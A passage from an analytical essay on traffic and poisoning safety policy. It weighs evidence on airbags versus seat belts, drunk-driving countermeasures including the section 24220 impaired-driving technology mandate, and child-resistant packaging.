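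Later measurements were lower still. Most estimates put effectiveness at 11 to 14 percent for an airbag without a belt and 42 to 45 percent for a belt. Gladwell gives 13 percent for the airbag alone, 43 percent for the belt alone and 47 percent for the two together. Official figures are often higher because they cover only frontal crashes. For those crashes, according to Mueller, the agency estimates a 34 percent reduction for airbags alone, 50 percent for belts alone and 61 percent for both.

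The latest official estimate, also given by Mueller, credits frontal airbags with saving 4,330 lives in 2019 and 70,059 in total up to then. That is a large achievement, but the annual figure is about a third of the 1977 forecast. Part of the shortfall is because seat belts now save many of the people an airbag might otherwise have saved.

### The cost of each life saved

In *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness*, Levitt and Porter (1999) argued that the usual methods overrated airbags and underrated belts. The richest American crash data come from a federal census of fatal crashes, which leaves out every crash that everybody survived. Suppose 100 unbelted drivers hit trees and 60 die, while 100 belted drivers hit similar trees and 30 die. Belts halved the deaths, but the census will include only the 60 unbelted and 30 belted drivers who died. Both groups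 will have a death rate of 100%, so belts will appear to do nothing.

Levitt and Porter solved this by keeping only people whose crash had killed someone in the *other* vehicle. Such a crash enters the census whether or not the person being studied survives. This left about 20,000 front-seat occupants in two-vehicle crashes from 1994 to 1997. They then adjusted for age, sex, vehicle weight, driving record, speed limit and other differences. In head-on car crashes, the estimated effectiveness of belts rose from 33 percent in the uncorrected data to 50 percent. Across all crashes, it was about 60 percent. The estimates for airbags were 16 percent in head-on crashes and about 9 percent overall.

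Earlier researchers had compared deaths in frontal crashes with deaths in other crashes, reasoning that airbags help only in frontal ones. But the first people to have airbags were more careful drivers than average. Careful drivers are more likely to be hit by others than to run into them, so they have fewer frontal crashes. When Levitt and Porter applied the usual method to their own data, they found airbags to be 42 percent effective in head-on crashes, far above the estimate from their own method.

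Fitting seat belts cost about $500 million a year, and belts saved slightly more than 15,000 lives in 1997, which works out to roughly $30,000 per life saved. Airbags for both front seats cost more than $4 billion a year and would save about 2,500 lives a year once every vehicle had them, or $1.6 million per life saved.

The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks here. The $30,000 covers the belts but not the police work and advertising that got people to wear them. The 60 percent estimate is also higher than most others. When Levitt and Porter compared people riding in the same car, their estimate for belts fell to between 35 and 38 percent, though with wide margins of error. Neither cost figure counts injuries prevented.

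Whether $1.6 million is too much depends on the value placed on a life. Evans calculated that driver airbags cost about twice what they were worth in 2003 and passenger airbags more than eight times. He counted each death as a loss of just under a million dollars, mostly in lost work. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, also counted lost quality of life, which raised the estimated benefits of all federal vehicle standards from $3.7 trillion to $17.3 trillion. If airbag benefits rose in the same proportion, driver airbags would be worth their cost, but passenger airbags still would not.

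### When airbags save more lives than belts

The forecast mattered so much because the share of deaths a device prevents is its effectiveness multiplied by its coverage. An airbag that prevents 13 percent of deaths and is in every car prevents 13 percent overall. Belts prevent 43 percent of deaths among the people who wear them, so they match airbags when about 30 percent of people (13/43) buckle up. If airbags had been 40 percent effective, belt use would have had to reach about 93 percent (40/43) to match them, which is higher than it has ever been in the United States.

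The table uses Gladwell's three figures to show the share of front-seat deaths prevented at different levels of belt use.

| Belt use among people in serious crashes | Belts, no airbags | Airbags in every car, nobody belted | Belts and airbags in every car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 6% | 13% | 18% |
| 30% | 13% | 13% | 23% |
| 75% | 32% | 13% | 39% |
| 91% | 39% | 13% | 44% |

Haddon's side was right about the United States in the 1970s. Belt use was around 14 percent, so universal airbags would have prevented about twice as many deaths as belts did, even at their true effectiveness of 13 percent. But Victoria's belt law had already raised use to 75 percent in its cities, and at that rate belts prevent more than twice as many deaths as airbags. Anyone who believed the forecast that airbags would be 40 percent effective could reasonably conclude that a belt law was hardly worth the political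 trouble, but given their true effectiveness, the law was clearly the better policy.

Roadside counts overstate belt use in serious crashes because unbelted people have such crashes at a higher rate. If their rate is twice that of belted people, roadside belt use must reach 46 percent before belts outperform airbags; if it is four times as high, belt use must reach 63 percent. The difference in crash rates was probably smaller in the 1970s, when most ordinary drivers went without belts, but airbags do have the advantage of also protecting reckless people.

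Airbags spread only as people replace their cars. Evans reports that the share of drivers with an airbag rose from 13 percent in 1994 to 60 percent in 2002. With airbags in half of all cars, the overall reduction is 6.5 percent, which seat belts would match at 15 percent use.

All these percentages describe what happens once a crash has begun. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object that such figures leave out risk compensation, so they can't show how a device changes the total number of deaths. Evans calculated that a 3 percent rise in average speed would be enough to cancel an airbag's benefit. With that rise, 100 potential deaths would become about 113, and an airbag that prevented 10 percent of them would leave 102. He admits that nobody has measured such an increase. Levitt and Porter checked whether people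 with airbags wear their belts less and found no sign of it.

### People killed by airbags

The speed that makes an airbag useful also makes it dangerous to anyone too close when it inflates. A 1972 American study using dummies and baboons found a risk to children. In Swedish tests reported in 1974, which used pigs to represent a child leaning on the dashboard, the airbag killed the pig in 8 of 24 trials. Yet in 1977 Ralph Nader held a press conference in Washington where an airbag simulator inflated in front of an unbelted three-year-old girl, to show that it was safe. In 1980 the agency still expected airbags to give unrestrained small children substantial protection.

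The agency estimates that front airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most were passengers, and more than 90 percent of those passengers were children and infants. Many of the infants were in rear-facing seats that put their heads next to the dashboard. Among drivers, short women were at particular risk because they sit close to the wheel. Of the 77 drivers on the agency's list by July 2003, 58 were women. Evans gives estimates that an airbag raised the risk of death for a child in the front seat by 84 percent if unbelted and 31 percent if belted.

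Airbags were more dangerous in the United States because they were meant to replace seat belts. American standards required them to protect unbelted dummies, so they had to inflate faster than in countries where standards were written for belted occupants. More than 80 percent of the people the airbags killed were unbelted or improperly restrained.

For every person killed this way, airbags saved more than 200, but the people who died were not a random sample of those who benefited. Evans argues that no doctor would give a vaccine to a patient known to be at greater risk from it, yet the government made short women buy airbags and then ask permission to disconnect them. This is a serious objection to the early airbags, and citing the ratio of lives saved to deaths doesn't answer it.

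In response, carmakers began to reduce the force of airbags in 1998 models, and by the 2007 model year every new passenger vehicle had to have sensors that adjust the bag for a small adult or a child seat. Meanwhile, a large publicity campaign told parents to put children in the back and short drivers to sit at least ten inches from the wheel. Deaths from inflating airbags fell by 90 percent between 1997 and 2002. Most cars on the road still had the older bags, so Evans credits much of the fall to changed behavior.

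NHTSA confirmed two such deaths in 2007 and one in 2008, and then stopped issuing regular counts. Kahane, who evaluated safety standards for the agency, later found that front airbags' effectiveness had stayed quite stable, although Evans had feared that weaker bags would also save fewer people.

A manufacturing defect caused a separate series of deaths. The Japanese supplier Takata used a propellant that could break down after years of heat and humidity, causing the metal inflator to burst and spray fragments at the driver. Mueller reports 23 confirmed deaths and more than 250 injuries in the United States. The recall covered tens of millions of vehicles, and millions still have the old airbags. Carmakers will replace the part free, but owners have to bring in their cars, so the repair depends on the kind of individual action that passive protection was supposed to make unnecessary.

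### Did faith in airbags delay belt laws?

Evans and Gladwell make the more serious charge that many people died because Haddon's followers pursued airbags instead of belt laws. Until the mid-1960s the United States had the lowest traffic death rates of the major industrial countries, per vehicle and per mile. By 2002 it had fallen to sixteenth in deaths per vehicle. Between 1979 and 2002, annual traffic deaths fell by 16 percent in the United States, 46 percent in Britain, 50 percent in Canada and 51 percent in Australia.

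Evans calculated how many fewer Americans would have died if the United States had matched each of the other three countries on total deaths, deaths per vehicle and, for Britain, deaths per mile. His seven estimates range from 163,000 to 267,000 fewer deaths over the period. He attributes about 96,000 deaths to late belt laws, assuming that Americans would otherwise have worn belts as much as Canadians did. Ontario's law took effect in January 1976, almost nine years before New York's. He estimates that airbags saved fewer than 10,000 lives over the same years.

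There is good evidence that airbag advocates undervalued belts. In a November 1983 television interview, Claybrook called airbags "much better than seat belts" and described belts as the most rejected technology available. Haddon wrote in 1984 that automatic protection should be the baseline for everyone, with belts as a supplement for people willing to use them. As Gladwell points out, the effectiveness figures support making belts the baseline and airbags the supplement.

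It is much harder to show that these views delayed the laws, because legislators in the 1970s had little interest in passing them anyway. The airbag campaign even helped produce the laws eventually, since carmakers lobbied for them to escape Dole's rule. Evans's figure of 96,000 is therefore an estimate of the delay's toll, whoever caused it. More support from Nader and Claybrook might well have brought some laws forward, but nobody can say by how many years.

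### Vehicle standards and the American lag

Defenders of Haddon's approach point to the lives that vehicle standards have saved. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the total at more than 860,000 between 1968 and 2019. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* breaks down an earlier count by standard. Seat belts, which are active protection, account for just over half of that count, 329,715 lives. But collapsible steering columns, which absorb energy in a crash, account for 79,989, more than all front airbags had saved by 2019. Evans himself calls the collapsible column a truly passive device, because most of the people it saves don't know it is there.

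These totals show that Haddon was right to want safer cars. But drivers in Britain, Canada and Australia got safer cars too, so the totals don't explain why the United States fell behind. Two injury researchers, Vernick and Teret, defended the American record by noting that deaths per mile fell by more than 70 percent between 1966 and 2001. Evans replied that the British rate fell by 84 percent over the same years.

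A stronger reply is that these countries differed in many other ways. Gladwell concedes this and mentions drunk driving. Evans adds that most American states allowed drivers a higher blood alcohol level than the other three countries, and that the United States raised its speed limits after the oil crisis. Total deaths are also a poor basis for comparing the United States with Britain, because the American population grew much faster. Rates per vehicle and per mile avoid this problem and still show a large gap.

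Belt use seems to explain little of the remaining gap between the American traffic death rate and those of Canada, Australia and Britain. According to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*, 11.5 of every 100,000 Americans died in traffic that year. Recent official counts put the rate at about 5 in Canada and Australia and about 2.5 in Britain. Americans drive more, but even per mile the British rate is less than half the American one. Vehicle occupants made up 58 percent of the American dead. If about half of them were unbelted, universal belt use would have prevented roughly 13 percent of all traffic deaths and lowered the rate to about 10, which is still twice Canada's.

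Car safety doesn't explain the recent changes in the American death rate either. Deaths per 100 million miles rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, but cars almost certainly did not become a quarter more dangerous in two years. The rise came during the pandemic, when Americans drove less at first and those still on the road drove more dangerously. Airbags, by then in nearly every car, could offset only a small part of the increase. The rate then fell to 1.19 in 2024, when 39,254 people died, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026).

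## Drunk driving: campaigns, police enforcement and devices in the car

In the United States, 21,113 people died in 1982 in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08 grams per deciliter, or 48 percent of all traffic deaths. That concentration is now the legal limit in every state except Utah. By 2023, deaths in such crashes had fallen to 12,429, or about 30 percent of the total, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026).

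Almost every car still starts when the driver is drunk, so built-in devices did not keep drunk drivers off the road. Drunk driving is therefore the hardest case to reconcile with the conclusion, drawn from the early seat belt campaigns, that policy cannot change behavior.

Annual drunk-driving deaths dropped below 10,000 in 2011 and then rose past 13,000 during the pandemic. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the best-known American campaign group on the issue, gives a more recent figure of 32 deaths a day, or a little under 12,000 a year, in its *HALT Drunk Driving Law*.

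### How much of the fall came from less drunk driving

Safer cars, seat belts and better trauma care also save people in crashes that drunk drivers cause. Comparing deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes with all other traffic deaths roughly adjusts for this. In 1982 there were 92 deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes for every 100 other traffic deaths, and in 2023 there were 44. If the ratio had stayed at 92, about 26,000 people would have died in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2023, about 14,000 more than did.

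Breath tests of ordinary drivers also show a decline in drunk driving. In a series of national roadside surveys, researchers stopped drivers at random on weekend nights and asked them for a voluntary, anonymous breath sample. The share at or above 0.08 fell from 7.5 percent in 1973 to 1.5 percent in 2013 and 2014.

In *Changes in traffic crash mortality rates attributed to use of alcohol*, Cummings, Rivara and colleagues (2006) estimated that between 1982 and 2001 the decline in drinking and driving saved about 153,000 lives, greater seat belt use about 129,000, and airbags about 4,300. The comparison with airbags is not a fair one, because they were rare for most of those years, but the two largest reductions in deaths both came from changes in behavior.

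It is much harder to say why people changed. Americans drank about a fifth less alcohol per person in the late 1990s than in the early 1980s, and the population grew older. Both changes would have reduced drunk driving under any policy. States also passed many laws within a few years of each other, while the police, the press and campaign groups were paying more attention to drunk driving. An estimate of one law's effect based on the fall in deaths after it passed can easily include the effects of the others.

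The gains also seem to have come mostly from people who were fairly easy to influence. Between 1996 and 2013-14, the share of weekend night drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or higher fell from 4.3 to 1.5 percent, but the alcohol-impaired share of traffic deaths stayed around 30 percent. The most likely explanation is that people who still drive drunk drink more heavily or drive more dangerously than those who stopped, much as people who still don't wear seat belts have more than their share of serious crashes.

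### Why deterrence fades

In October 1967 Britain made it an offense to drive with a blood alcohol concentration above 0.08 and let the police demand breath tests from drivers who had crashed, committed a traffic offense or given other grounds for suspicion. Ross (1973), in *Law, Science, and Accidents*, compared casualties at different times of the week. Deaths and serious injuries at first fell by about two-thirds on weekend nights, when many drivers have been drinking, but showed no comparable change during commuting hours, when few have. Weather, traffic or safer cars are therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

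The improvement wore off within a few years. Heavy publicity had led drivers to expect frequent tests, but the police could not test at random and made little use of the powers they had. Drivers gradually learned from their own and their friends' trips that the real chance of getting caught was low. In *Deterring the Drinking Driver* (1982), the sociologist Ross described the same sharp fall and return in several other countries. He concluded that threats of punishment work only while people believe them, and that harsher penalties add little if the chance of arrest stays small.

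A local episode supports this explanation. In 1975 the chief constable of Cheshire, in northwest England, ordered officers to breath-test every driver who crashed or broke a traffic law during drinking hours. The law had not changed, but the police used it more often. Crashes fell while the operation lasted and rose again afterwards.

The odds of being arrested for drunk driving in the United States are still low. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, and American police make roughly a million drunk-driving arrests in a typical year, or about one for every 127 episodes. Deaths are rarer, at about one for every 10,000 episodes. Someone who drives home drunk once a month can expect to do so for about ten years before being arrested, and most of those trips will make drunk driving seem safe.

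The speed of punishment also seems to matter. Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina studied 46 states over several decades in *Effects of Drivers' License Suspension Policies on Alcohol-Related Crash Involvement* (2007). Laws that let police take a driver's license at arrest reduced drinking drivers' involvement in fatal crashes by about 5 percent. Suspensions that courts imposed after conviction, often months later, had no clear effect.

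### Random breath tests and checkpoints

If Ross was right, frequent and visible testing should produce a lasting reduction. The Australian state of New South Wales began doing this in December 1982. Police set up conspicuous roadside stations and breath-tested every driver they pulled over, whether or not they suspected drinking. In the first year they did about one test for every three licensed drivers. Fatal crashes fell by about a fifth, and the reduction lasted for years, unlike the one in Britain.

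American police work under tighter constitutional limits. At a sobriety checkpoint they may stop every car, but they can test only drivers who show signs of drinking. *Effectiveness of Sobriety Checkpoints for Reducing Alcohol-Involved Crashes* (Elder, Shults and colleagues, 2002) reviewed evaluations of these checkpoints and of random testing. The median reduction in alcohol-related crashes was 18 percent for random testing and 20 percent for American-style checkpoints. A 2014 update found a smaller median reduction, about 9 percent, in fatal crashes involving alcohol.

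Most of these studies compare crashes before and after a program began, often with a neighboring area as a control. Police tend to start programs after a bad year, and crashes would often have fallen somewhat even without the program. The programs that someone chose to evaluate were also probably better run than most.

Tennessee provides one of the clearer American tests of police enforcement. In 1994 and 1995 its police held nearly 900 checkpoints, compared with about a dozen in a normal year. About 144,000 drivers passed through, and officers arrested 773 of them for drunk driving, about one in 190. Evaluators estimated that the checkpoints reduced fatal crashes involving drunk drivers by about 20 percent. Taking 773 people off the road for a night can't account for that reduction, so the checkpoints must have worked mainly by deterring drivers who saw or heard about them.

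### Mass-media campaigns

Advertising against drunk driving has a better record than early advertising for seat belts. Elder, Shults and colleagues (2004) found eight studies good enough to include in their systematic review, *Effectiveness of mass media campaigns for reducing drinking and driving and alcohol-involved crashes*. The median reduction in alcohol-related crashes was 13 percent, and the middle half of the results ranged from 6 to 14 percent.

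These were unusually good campaigns, with careful planning, tested messages and enough airtime to reach most of the audience. They also generally ran in places that already had active enforcement. In the Australian state of Victoria, for example, a hard-hitting television campaign began in 1989 just as the police greatly expanded random breath testing. Combining the two made sense, because publicity makes drivers think a test is more likely and patrols make the publicity believable. The 13 percent is therefore evidence of what advertising can add where the police are already active, but poor evidence of what it would achieve alone.

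The reviewers found no clear difference in effect between campaigns that warned of arrest and those that showed the injuries drunk drivers cause. Eight studies are too few to settle this, but the result counts against the idea that advertising works only by publicizing police enforcement.

### Alcohol limits and the drinking age

American states lowered their blood alcohol limits for drivers from 0.10 to 0.08 over about twenty years, the last of them after Congress threatened in 2000 to withhold highway money. Shults, Elder and colleagues (2001), in *Reviews of evidence regarding interventions to reduce alcohol-impaired driving*, found a median reduction of 7 percent in alcohol-related deaths from the change to 0.08. Fell and Scherer (2017) pooled international studies in *Estimation of the Potential Effectiveness of Lowering the Blood Alcohol Concentration Limit* and estimated that lowering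 the limit to 0.05 would cut fatal alcohol-related crashes by a further 11 percent.

Utah and Scotland both lowered their blood alcohol limits for drivers to 0.05, with different results. Utah's limit took effect at the end of 2018, and in 2019 its rate of fatal crashes per mile was about 20 percent below the 2016 level, compared with a fall of about 6 percent in the rest of the country. Scotland lowered its limit in December 2014. In *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits for drivers*, Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues (2019) compared Scotland with England and Wales, which kept a limit of 0.08, and found no reduction in crashes. They suggested that Scottish police had not enforced the new limit enough. The Scottish study deserves more weight, because Utah is a small state with few drinkers and one good year there could be partly luck. The Scottish result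 also fits what Ross found in Britain half a century earlier.

The evidence on the drinking age is stronger, partly because many states lowered it in the early 1970s and later raised it again. In the 2001 review, crashes among the affected age groups rose by a median of 10 percent after states lowered the drinking age and fell by 16 percent after they raised it. A 1984 federal law threatened to withhold highway money from states that allowed sales to people under 21, and all of them complied by 1988.

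In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, Carpenter and Dobkin (2009) compared Americans just under 21 with those just over it, rather than comparing states. The two groups differ in little except that the older one can legally buy alcohol. Traffic deaths jumped by about 15 percent at the twenty-first birthday. This shows that legal access matters at 21, though an age limit of 18 might only move some of the jump to younger, less experienced drivers. In *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, Miron and Tetelbaum (2009) are more skeptical. They found that the benefit came mostly from states that had raised the age on their own, with little effect where Congress forced the change. The states that acted willingly probably also enforced the law better.

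A drinking age is a behavior-change policy, but it works largely through shops and bars, which can lose their licenses for violating it. Joan Claybrook's argument that a few companies are easier to regulate than millions of drivers therefore partly applies to the drinking age.

### What MADD changed

In May 1980 a drunk driver killed thirteen-year-old Cari Lightner in Fair Oaks, California. He had several earlier convictions and was out on bail for another hit-and-run. Her mother, Candace Lightner, founded MADD that year after learning that he would probably spend little time in prison.

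At the time, many judges and jurors saw a drunk driver who killed someone as an ordinary person who had been unlucky. MADD's members, many of them bereaved parents, sat in courtrooms, published judges' sentencing records and told reporters about the people who had died. They objected to the word "accident" because it suggested that nobody was to blame. Haddon also disliked the word, but he wanted to set the question of blame aside.

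MADD was also very effective in legislatures. States passed hundreds of drunk-driving laws in the early 1980s, and Lightner stood beside President Reagan when he signed the drinking-age law, which Reagan had at first opposed. Starting in 1988, a Harvard project persuaded writers of popular television shows to include designated drivers, people who agree to stay sober and drive the others home.

Nobody has measured how much these changes in attitude reduced deaths, and measuring it may be impossible. The changes reached the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group, and they helped produce the laws whose effects researchers try to measure separately. Still, the roadside surveys suggest that changing norms explain much of the decline in drunk driving. The chance of arrest stayed low, so fear of the police alone can't easily explain why the share of drivers at or above 0.08 fell by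 four-fifths.

### Breath-test interlocks for convicted drivers

An alcohol interlock keeps a car from starting until the driver gives a breath sample with little or no alcohol in it. It also requires further samples during the trip, so that a drunk driver can't just have a sober friend start the car. Courts and licensing agencies order interlocks for people with drunk-driving convictions.

The best evidence on ignition interlocks comes from a randomized trial in Maryland, *Effects of ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers with multiple alcohol offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999), which assigned nearly 1,400 repeat offenders to either an interlock program or the usual treatment. In the first year, the interlock group had about 64 percent fewer alcohol-related traffic violations. The difference disappeared once the program ended. Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011) found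 the same pattern across 15 studies in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving*. While the device was in the car, re-arrest rates were a median of 67 percent lower than among comparable offenders without one. After it was removed, the two groups' rates were about the same.

Interlocks therefore prevent drunk driving while they are installed but do not change drivers' behavior afterward. Belt laws made buckling up a habit, but a year of breath tests evidently does not get drivers into the habit of driving sober.

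Estimates of how much ignition interlock laws reduce deaths vary. *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) found 15 percent fewer alcohol-involved deaths in the 18 states that required interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers than in states that did not. *Ignition Interlock Laws* (McGinty, Tung and colleagues, 2017) estimated a 7 percent reduction in fatal crashes involving drivers above the limit.

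The lower estimate is easier to believe. Fewer than one in ten drivers at or above 0.08 in fatal crashes have a drunk-driving conviction from the previous five years, so even if interlocks worked perfectly on every recently convicted driver, they could prevent at most about a tenth of the deaths. Many convicted drivers never install the device. For the laws to reduce deaths by 15 percent, they would have to deter many drivers who have no conviction. That is possible, but neither study shows it directly.

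### Section 24220

To reach drivers without a conviction, the device would have to be in every car. In 2019 a drunk driver going the wrong way on an interstate in Kentucky killed the Abbas family of Northville, Michigan. Burke reports in *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech* that Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan then pushed for a mandate, which Congress included in the infrastructure law of November 2021 as section 24220.

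The section requires regulators to mandate technology in new passenger vehicles that passively monitors how someone is driving to identify whether the person may be impaired, passively detects a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit, or does both. In either case, the technology must then "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation." NHTSA reads "passive" much as Haddon did, so a court-ordered interlock would not qualify, because the driver has to blow into it.

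NHTSA had until November 2024 to issue the rule, with a possible three-year extension. It asked for public comment in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 distinct comments, but has not taken the next step in the rulemaking. It gave several reasons for this in its February 2026 report to Congress.

The main obstacle is that no commercially available technology detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, according to two reviews in 2024. Since 2008, NHTSA and a carmakers' group have been developing sensors that measure alcohol in a driver's breath or through the skin. Several states have put the breath sensor into government vehicles, but drivers must blow toward this version, so it is not yet passive. Cameras that watch the driver's eyes and face are already common, but most look for drowsiness or distraction. In its 2024 notice, NHTSA listed telling one kind of impairment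 from another as an unsolved problem.

The next difficulty is that a federal standard must, by law, be objective enough for a carmaker to know in advance whether a vehicle will pass. The agency has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's exhalation, but it has no production cars with alcohol sensors on which to develop the full test. This is partly because there is no rule yet, and carmakers have little reason to install the sensors before they have to. But the agency has reason to worry about objectivity, since a court sent back the original airbag rule in 1972 over an imprecise test dummy.

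Regulators must also decide how the car should respond to an impaired driver. Refusing to start is simple enough, but if a camera detects impairment at 60 miles an hour, stopping the car in its lane could cause a crash.

### Why 99.9 percent accuracy produces millions of errors

NHTSA's most important objection concerns false alarms. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. If 127 million of these involve an alcohol-impaired driver, that is about one trip in 1,800. A device that correctly classifies 99.9 percent of sober trips and 99.9 percent of impaired trips would miss only 127,000 impaired trips a year. But it would also wrongly flag about 227 million sober trips, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

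| Accuracy on each trip | Sober trips flagged | Impaired trips missed | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127,000 | 64% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 12,700 | 15% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 1,270 | 2% |

NHTSA writes that 99.9 percent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. But applying a 0.1 percent error rate to the agency's trip figure gives 227 million errors, and its range would fit an error rate ten to a hundred times lower. The report does not show the calculation, so the agency may have assumed that most trips carry no risk of error. With 227 million errors, the average licensed driver would face about one false alarm a year.

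The calculation assumes 127 million episodes of drunk driving, a figure from a survey in which people reported their own behavior. Many probably did not admit to driving drunk or did not realize they were over the limit. If the true number were ten times higher, only about 15 percent of the alarms would be false, but there would still be more than 225 million false alarms.

It also treats every sober trip as equally likely to set off the device. That may be roughly right for a camera, which could misclassify a tired driver or one with an eye condition as drunk, and might do so repeatedly to the same people. It is probably wrong for a good breath or skin sensor, which might often read 0.07 as 0.08 but should almost never read 0.08 in someone who has drunk nothing. Most of the sensor's errors would then affect people who had been drinking and were near the limit, and the total could be far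 below 227 million.

Even at the high figure, the device could still do more good than harm. MADD cites an estimate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once every car has it. NHTSA values preventing a death at about $14.1 million, so saving 10,000 lives would be worth $141 billion, or about $620 for each of 227 million false alarms. Most people would probably put the cost of a delayed trip below that, though not if they were trying to reach a hospital or escape from someone violent. But the public might not tolerate so many false alarms. Congress abolished the seat belt interlock in 1974 because of far fewer stranded drivers.

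### The "kill switch" dispute

Opponents call the mandated technology a "kill switch." In the summer of 2026, posts claiming that the government could shut down people's cars from 2027 spread widely on social media. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports, in *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*, both rejected the claim. Section 24220 calls for a system in the car that responds to the driver's condition, and its definition does not call for remote control. The requirement also could not apply to new cars in 2027, because the law gives carmakers at least two years after a final rule. Fix (2026) wrote in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* that NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule as of late October.

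The opponents also have better arguments. Representative Michael Cloud of Texas told Moran (2026), in *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*, that public money should not pay for a system that "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect." Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky asked how a driver could appeal what he called a "roadside conviction" by the car, according to Tennant (2026), in *House Kills Massie's Anti-“Kill Switch” Amendment*. Tennant adds worries about hackers and about who would see the data. Representative Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, who has a bill to repeal the mandate, objects to the cost as well as the loss of privacy, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

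MADD replies that drivers who aren't drunk wouldn't notice the technology. It points out that the law does not authorize anyone to collect, store or sell drivers' data, and it rejects any system that gives the police or the government access. It puts the initial cost of the breath sensor at $150 to $200 per car, and says a software update to existing cameras could cost less than $10. It also says the technology already exists. One supplier announced in September 2025 that its cameras can detect alcohol impairment, and another has a contract to put such a system into two Japanese models in 2028.

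MADD has much the better case on cost. At $200 for each of roughly 16 million new vehicles a year, the sensors would cost about $3.2 billion annually. If they eventually saved 10,000 lives a year, that would be $320,000 per life, a fifth of Levitt and Porter's estimate for airbags. The opponents have a point about privacy, because section 24220 does not forbid data collection, and MADD's own position suggests that a ban on it would not hurt the program. MADD is too optimistic about the technology's readiness. A supplier's announcement does not establish how often a system is wrong, and NHTSA knows of no technology that is even claimed to come close to 99.9 percent accuracy.

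Congress has voted on the mandate several times without repealing it. In November 2023 the House rejected Massie's attempt to defund it by 229 to 201 (The Federalist, 2023). He tried again on January 22, 2026, and lost 268 to 164, with 57 Republicans voting against him. In May, Perry's amendment to strike the section from the law failed in the House transportation committee by 37 to 27, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*.

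Opponents won their first vote of the year in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment by Cloud, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and Washington Democrat Marie Gluesenkamp Perez. The committee says the amendment prevents implementation of section 24220 but preserves money for driver safety research. MADD's chief executive, Stacey Stewart, said it turned a safety requirement into "the possibility of a study." The committee then approved the whole transportation spending bill 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026).

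That bill has not become law. A stopgap measure funds the government until December 11, and the Senate's appropriators released their own drafts of all twelve spending bills in November, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). If the final act keeps the House provision, it will block spending on the rule for the fiscal year but leave section 24220 in force. Opponents may get another chance to repeal the section in 2027, when Davis (2026) expects a new Congress to write the next long-term transportation law (*Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*).

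## Child-resistant packaging and whether protection makes people careless

In 1970, Congress passed a law that brought child-resistant caps into American homes, and researchers can now use decades of death records to judge them.

At one point, about 500 American children under five died each year after swallowing medicines or household products, according to *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005), a guide from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the packaging law. The government began with warnings. A 1960 law required warning labels, and a Missouri pharmacist's local Poison Prevention Week became a national event, but the poisonings continued.

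In 1966 James Goddard, who had written the 1962 paper on passive measures with Haddon and now headed the Food and Drug Administration, brought aspirin makers together with poison experts. The makers agreed to sell children's aspirin in bottles of no more than 36 low-dose tablets, which would limit the harm if a child swallowed them all. A subcommittee began to study safety caps.

Two field trials convinced Congress. Around Fort Lewis and McChord Air Force Base in Washington State, military families got their prescriptions in vials that opened only with a push and a turn. They reported 27 poisonings, compared with the 210 researchers projected without the vials. The projection may be off, but it would have to be far too high to explain the gap. In Essex County, Ontario, ten years of vigorous education had achieved little. Local pediatricians and pharmacists then introduced child-resistant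 caps for all prescription tablets and capsules, and poisonings fell about as sharply as in Washington. Essex County provided the direct comparison of education and packaging that Haddon and Goddard had lacked in 1962.

### How a cap passes the test

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act requires packaging that is "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly," though the packaging need not keep out every child.

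Testers give packages to pairs of children aged 42 to 51 months, who have five minutes to open them. Those who fail watch a demonstration and get another five minutes. A package passes if no more than 20 percent of 200 children open it, so up to 40 of them can open a legal cap within ten minutes. The cap delays a child, possibly long enough for an adult to notice.

Originally, 90 of 100 adults aged 18 to 45 also had to open and close the package within five minutes. This half of the test was too easy. In a 1986 study, the commission found that many poisoned children had taken their grandparents' drugs, often from bottles with the cap loose or missing. It then tried the packaging on adults up to 75, and many of the older ones couldn't open it. Since January 1998, most packages have had to pass with adults aged 50 to 70.

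### Rodgers's estimate of the lives saved

Bragg (2025), in *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*, counts 216 poisoning deaths among children under five in 1972 and 42 in 1992. Child-resistant caps can't explain all of the decline, because accidental deaths of children were falling generally and families were using different drugs.

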